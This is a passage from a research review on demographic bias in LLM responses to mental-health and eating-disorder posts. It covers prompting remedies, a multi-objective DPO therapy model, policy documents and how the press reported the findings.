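Each model recognised suicide risk and offered crisis resources at similar rates for marginalised and majority identities, with differences of less than two percentage points. No model refused to engage with marginalised posters more often than with majority posters. Goel and colleagues suggest that disparities may have shrunk as models improved. That explanation is not needed to account for their result, because GPT-4 also showed little difference when Gabriel's team held the posts constant. Goel and colleagues also did not measure empathy with EPITOME, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

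Some models did explain a person's distress differently depending on the poster's identity. On the self-harm posts, Gemini attributed the distress to the writer's identity in 8.7% of replies to marginalised posters and 0.3% of replies to majority ones, although the posts made no such connection. The rate for immigrants was 34%. In one case, the reply mentioned "financial worries" to a White poster but "your immigration status" to an immigrant. Another model response told a Black poster whose only close friend had died that people often expect Black people to be the strong ones.

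An AI judge identified these attributions, and one of the researchers agreed with it on 49 of the 50 replies selected for checking. Such attributions were rare for most identities, and some might be correct. But they show a weakness in empathy scores, because a stereotype phrased as specific understanding could raise a reply's interpretation score. Goel and colleagues point out that apparent gains in empathy towards marginalised users could partly come from such assumptions.

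Only some later studies are relevant to the finding about Asian posters. For *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) gave four models 300 first-person accounts of emotional experiences, varying the person's stated age, gender and culture across 315 combinations. They scored the replies with EPITOME. Across all four models, empathy was lowest when the person came from a "Confucian" culture, a category that covers much of East Asia. One model's replies to these users typically included words such as "filial" and "piety", which suggests that stereotyped references to culture had replaced attention to feelings.

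The accounts stayed the same, so topic cannot explain that difference. It is some evidence that models respond less warmly to people they classify as East Asian. But culture is not the same as race, the models received the information explicitly, and the scores share the weaknesses of the EPITOME scheme. The effects also tended to shrink, and sometimes reversed, when Malik and colleagues combined several characteristics, as they are combined in any real person.

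A controlled study of eating disorders did find a racial difference. For *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) took 97 questions from an online pro-anorexia community and attached short user profiles that varied race, gender and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered each question. An AI judge scored the replies from 0 to 100 for safety, checking for example whether they encouraged disordered eating or helped someone hide symptoms.

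All three models gave safer answers to White users than to Black or Asian users asking the same question. The gaps were generally under five points, and answers to Black and Asian users did not differ significantly. Body size mattered far more. Answers to users with a low BMI scored about 15 points higher than answers to users with a high BMI in two models, and 25 points higher in the third. Wang and colleagues think these gaps reflect a stereotype that the typical person with an eating disorder is a thin White woman.

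The judge's ratings matched a clinician's 74% of the time and underestimated the risk more often than they overestimated it. But the comparison used identical questions, so differences in what people asked cannot explain the racial gap. The models were more careful with users who matched the stereotype, and a score for warmth would not necessarily reflect that difference.

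## Remedies, recommendations and press coverage

Gabriel and colleagues also tried to close the racial gaps by instructing GPT-4 either not to use a poster's race, gender or age (the blind prompt) or to use them (the aware prompt). In theory, a responder who ignores race should treat everyone alike. The researchers thought that telling the model to consider race might also help, by alerting it to possible bias.

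### What the two prompts changed

With the blind prompt, GPT-4's replies were still less warm to Black posters than to White posters (p < 0.02) and less empathetic overall to Black posters than to posters of unknown race (p < 0.01). GPT-4 may have kept responding to details that hinted at race, or the gaps may have come from differences in topic, which an instruction about race would not have removed.

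The aware prompt was the only one of the five under which Gabriel and colleagues found no significant difference in GPT-4's empathy between racial groups. They cite research in which raising race explicitly sometimes counteracted people's implicit bias. Gabriel told MIT News that the structure of the input and the context it supplies strongly affect the reply.

The other two models gave mixed results. GPT-3.5's overall empathy still differed significantly between groups under both prompts. The blind prompt left no significant differences in Mental-LLaMA's overall empathy, although it had failed with GPT-4.

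In the May 2024 version, Gabriel and colleagues wrote that the aware prompt worked for both GPT-4 and Mental-LLaMA, without warning of mixed results. In the final version, they say that the remedy depends on the model and leave the search for a "universally fair prompt" to future work. A developer who adopted the aware prompt would therefore have to retest it with every new model.

### Why "no significant gap" does not mean equal treatment

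A significance test can easily miss a real gap between small groups, because chance can also produce large gaps between them. The audit had 58 Asian and 47 White posters, both fewer than the 64 samples the team had wanted for its experiment. With two groups of that size, a t-test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.55 standard deviations and will miss many smaller ones. With the 253 Black posters and 520 posters of unknown race, it has the same chance of detecting a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations, so the lack of a significant gap between those two groups is more informative.

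Under the aware prompt, GPT-4's overall empathy averaged 0.52 for posters under 25 and 0.67 for older ones. This gap was not statistically significant, probably because there were so few older posters, even though it was nearly three times the significant gap between Black and White posters in the human replies.

To show that the aware prompt reduced the racial gap, the authors would need to compare the gap's size with and without the prompt, because a p-value can move from just under 0.05 to just over it when the averages have hardly changed. The paper reports no such comparison. To show that GPT-4 treated the groups equally, they would also need to decide how large a gap would be harmless and then show that the true gap is smaller.

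A prompt could also equalize scores by making replies less empathetic for everyone. Under the blind prompt, GPT-4 averaged 1.64 for emotional reaction to posters it took to be women and 1.65 to those it took to be men. Under the aware prompt, the averages were 1.45 and 1.30. These groups may have been small, but the figures show why a fairness result should be reported with the level of empathy each group received.

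### The cost of using inferred race

The aware prompt can work only if GPT-4 infers the poster's race. In the final version, the authors added a check of GPT-4's guesses. One of them read 100 random posts and recorded race, age and gender only where the text supported a judgment. GPT-4's guesses matched this author's on race in 94% of posts, age in 84% and gender in 81%. The race figure may overstate GPT-4's ability to infer race, because posts where neither could tell also counted as agreement.

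Most of the disagreements arose where the reader found too little evidence and GPT-4 guessed anyway. In those cases, a model following the aware prompt could tailor its reply to an identity that the person never revealed and may not have.

Someone who writes about self-harm under a pseudonym may not want software to guess their race, even correctly. The authors warn developers about "potentially privacy-invading demographic inference", and that warning also applies to their own remedy.

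Using race can also lead to stereotyping. In Goel and colleagues' study, a model attributed an immigrant's distress to immigration status without any basis in the post. Gabriel's team scored the aware replies only for empathy, using EPITOME, which does not penalise stereotypes. The two clinicians rated only replies written with the forum prompt, so they did not assess the remedy.

### What the authors recommended

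The final paper recommends that developers of mental-health chatbots design the model's instructions carefully to avoid bias and evaluate chatbots rigorously, including for differences between demographic groups. The authors also ask developers to consider the privacy risks of inferring demographics, and they urge lawmakers to regulate. They suggest that researchers use larger samples, involve more clinicians and run long-term studies of bias with human participants. They concede that their preferred measure, patients' outcomes, is harder to use at scale.

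The abstracts of both versions mention "safety guidelines", but the May 2024 version contained neither the two numbered recommendations nor the call for long-term studies. The guidelines remain general and do not specify how large a gap is acceptable, how many posts a test needs or how often developers should repeat it.

Testing across groups is a sounder recommendation than prompting models to consider a user's demographics, because developers can do it without guessing the race of anyone seeking help. They can use altered posts or volunteers who state their own identity.

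US lawmakers have since given chatbots a lot of attention. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills introduced in state legislatures that year, 16 of which became law. But two prominent policy documents on mental-health chatbots do not address testing across groups.

In its *Science & Tech Spotlight* of November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any AI chatbot to support mental health. The report's key takeaways cover authorisation, chatbots' tendency to agree with users, weak guardrails, potential harm, unproven effectiveness and changing regulation, but not differences between demographic groups. Experts cited by GAO also want more high-quality studies, in line with the call for better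 evidence.

The other is California's SB 903, which would have stopped companies from offering or advertising therapy by a companion chatbot, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. It would also have restricted licensed therapists to using AI for administrative or supplementary support. The Assembly passed it by 71 votes to 4, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The senator's summary lists no requirement to compare results across groups, so the veto does not appear to have affected such testing.

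### Training a therapy model on several goals

At UCLA, Gabriel has moved from testing existing models to training new ones. She supervised the work behind *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, which Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues posted in February 2026. The researchers asked people what they wanted instead of having a model use their apparent race to guess what they needed.

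The researchers surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the past two years. The respondents were 124 UCLA students and 211 people from Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. They rated five qualities of a therapist: empathy, active listening, trust and rapport, support for self-motivated change, and respect for the patient's autonomy. Empathy came first for 62.7% of them, but the average ratings for all five fell between 4.16 and 4.35 out of 5. The researchers added safety as a sixth criterion because they considered it non-negotiable.

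They then turned 150 of the survey responses into simulated patients. Each profile listed a person's age, gender, ethnicity, diagnoses, preferences and attitudes to AI, and GPT-5 played the patient. The team used 100 profiles for training and 50 for testing.

The model they trained was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. It wrote five replies to each of 2,379 Reddit posts from the EPITOME data. For each post, 50 simulated patients ranked the replies on each criterion, and the researchers kept the best and worst as a pair. A standard technique called direct preference optimisation (DPO) then made the model more likely to write replies like the preferred one. The multi-objective version adds a second goal. With equal weight on empathy and safety, training tries to minimise this quantity for each pair:

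L = −log σ(2βΔ − m)

Δ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the more empathetic reply and away from the less empathetic one. β controls how close the model stays to its starting point, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The safety term, m, is the more empathetic reply's safety score minus the other's, as estimated by a separate model. Training pushes the model more strongly towards the more empathetic reply when that reply is also safer (m is positive) and less strongly when it is less safe (m is negative).

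The researchers compared models trained with five methods, plus the original Mistral and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 600 new posts. For each pair of models, the simulated patients voted on which reply was more empathetic and which was safer. The table gives each trained model's average win rate against the other six.

| Training method | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
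| Multi-objective DPO on empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| A single formula treating both as main goals | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Separate empathy and safety models, merged | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Imitating the most empathetic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |

Training the model for safety as well as empathy lowered its empathy win rate by 16 points and raised its safety win rate by about 15. Win rates are comparative, so a safety win rate of 47.8% does not mean that fewer than half the replies were safe. The model trained only on empathy ranked fourth of seven on safety, behind models trained for safety but ahead of GPT-4o. It also ranked ahead of the original Mistral model it started from, so empathy training had not made it less safe.

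The safety gain shrank when the researchers trained a model on all five patient criteria plus safety. The simulated patients preferred this model overall in 74.1% of comparisons, against 1.1% for the original Mistral. Its safety win rate was 52.3%, not significantly different from Mistral's 46.8%. Beikzadeh and colleagues write that safety must be a "hard constraint", but their formula weighs it against other considerations, which reduces the incentive for an unsafe reply without ruling one out.

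Six licensed clinicians then compared the six-criterion model with the original Mistral on 100 of the posts, without knowing which model produced each reply. They preferred the trained model more often on every criterion, though by smaller margins for safety and overall preference. They agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.184 for safety and 0.048 for overall preference.

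The researchers also used the clinicians' ratings to check GPT-5's. On overall preference, GPT-5 matched the clinicians' majority on 70.3% of the posts without a tie, while individual clinicians matched the majority of their colleagues on 65.5%. But GPT-5 chose the trained model for all of those posts, so the 70.3% shows only how often most clinicians preferred that model. On safety, where GPT-5's choices varied, it did worse than the clinicians, at 71.6% against 80.0%. The clinicians never compared the empathy-only model with the one trained on empathy and safety, so the evidence for the trade-off comes from GPT-5 alone.

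Gabriel and her co-authors acknowledge other limits to the study. They tested one small base model, worked only in English and judged immediate replies instead of patients' progress. They think the most promising near-term uses of AI are training counsellors and drafting replies for therapists to review.

Of the simulated patients, 31.3% were Asian, 28.7% Black and 28.0% White, but the main results give no breakdown by race. Such a breakdown would show whether patients of different races preferred different replies. To test for the racial bias Gabriel studied, the researchers would instead have to compare the model's replies to posters of different races.

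In the abstract of an April talk at the University of Southern California, Gabriel says that scalability and safety in language models are growing apart. USC CAIS's *Saadia Gabriel Seminar* (2026) presents the therapy work as a way to align chatbots with both clinical guidance and patients' perspectives. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Human in the machine* lists the limits of replicating human evaluation with AI agents among the topics of her Toronto talk. These limits apply directly to a study in which GPT-5 stood in for patients.

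### How the press reported the study

MIT News covered the paper in December 2024 and reported Gabriel's initial scepticism about mental-health chatbots. The article gives the main figures correctly but makes one clear error about the experiment with altered posts, stating that GPT-4 was less affected than people by demographic cues "with the exception of Black female posters". In the paper, that exception applies to the crowd workers, who showed Black women less empathy when the cue was implicit. Their average empathy towards Black women differed by 0.09 between implicit and explicit cues, compared with 0.03 for GPT-4.

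The article also repeats the 48% figure without explaining that it matches only one clinician's scores, and it presents the aware prompt as effective without mentioning the mixed results for the other two models. It states that the Belgian man died "as a result of" an exchange with a chatbot, although that link rests on his widow's account.

The Financial Times mentioned the study in September 2025, in an article that The Irish Times republished as *AI medical tools downplay symptoms in women and ethnic minorities*. The article opens with AI tools used by doctors and groups the study with research on medical advice and social workers' case notes. But Gabriel's team tested replies to Reddit posts. No doctor used the model, and the team did not measure health outcomes. The article also omits two important findings: clinicians rated GPT-4's replies as warmer than the human ones, and human replies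 showed a similar racial gap.

Ghassemi told the newspaper that some patients could receive much less supportive guidance "based purely on their perceived race". The audit cannot establish this, because it did not separate race from topic, and the experiment that isolated race found little change in GPT-4's empathy. "Much less" is also strong wording for gaps of 2% to 17%.

OpenAI replied that many of the studies had evaluated an older version of GPT-4 and that it had since improved the model's accuracy. Gabriel did test a version from 2023, but better accuracy would not mean that a newer model responds with equal warmth to everyone.
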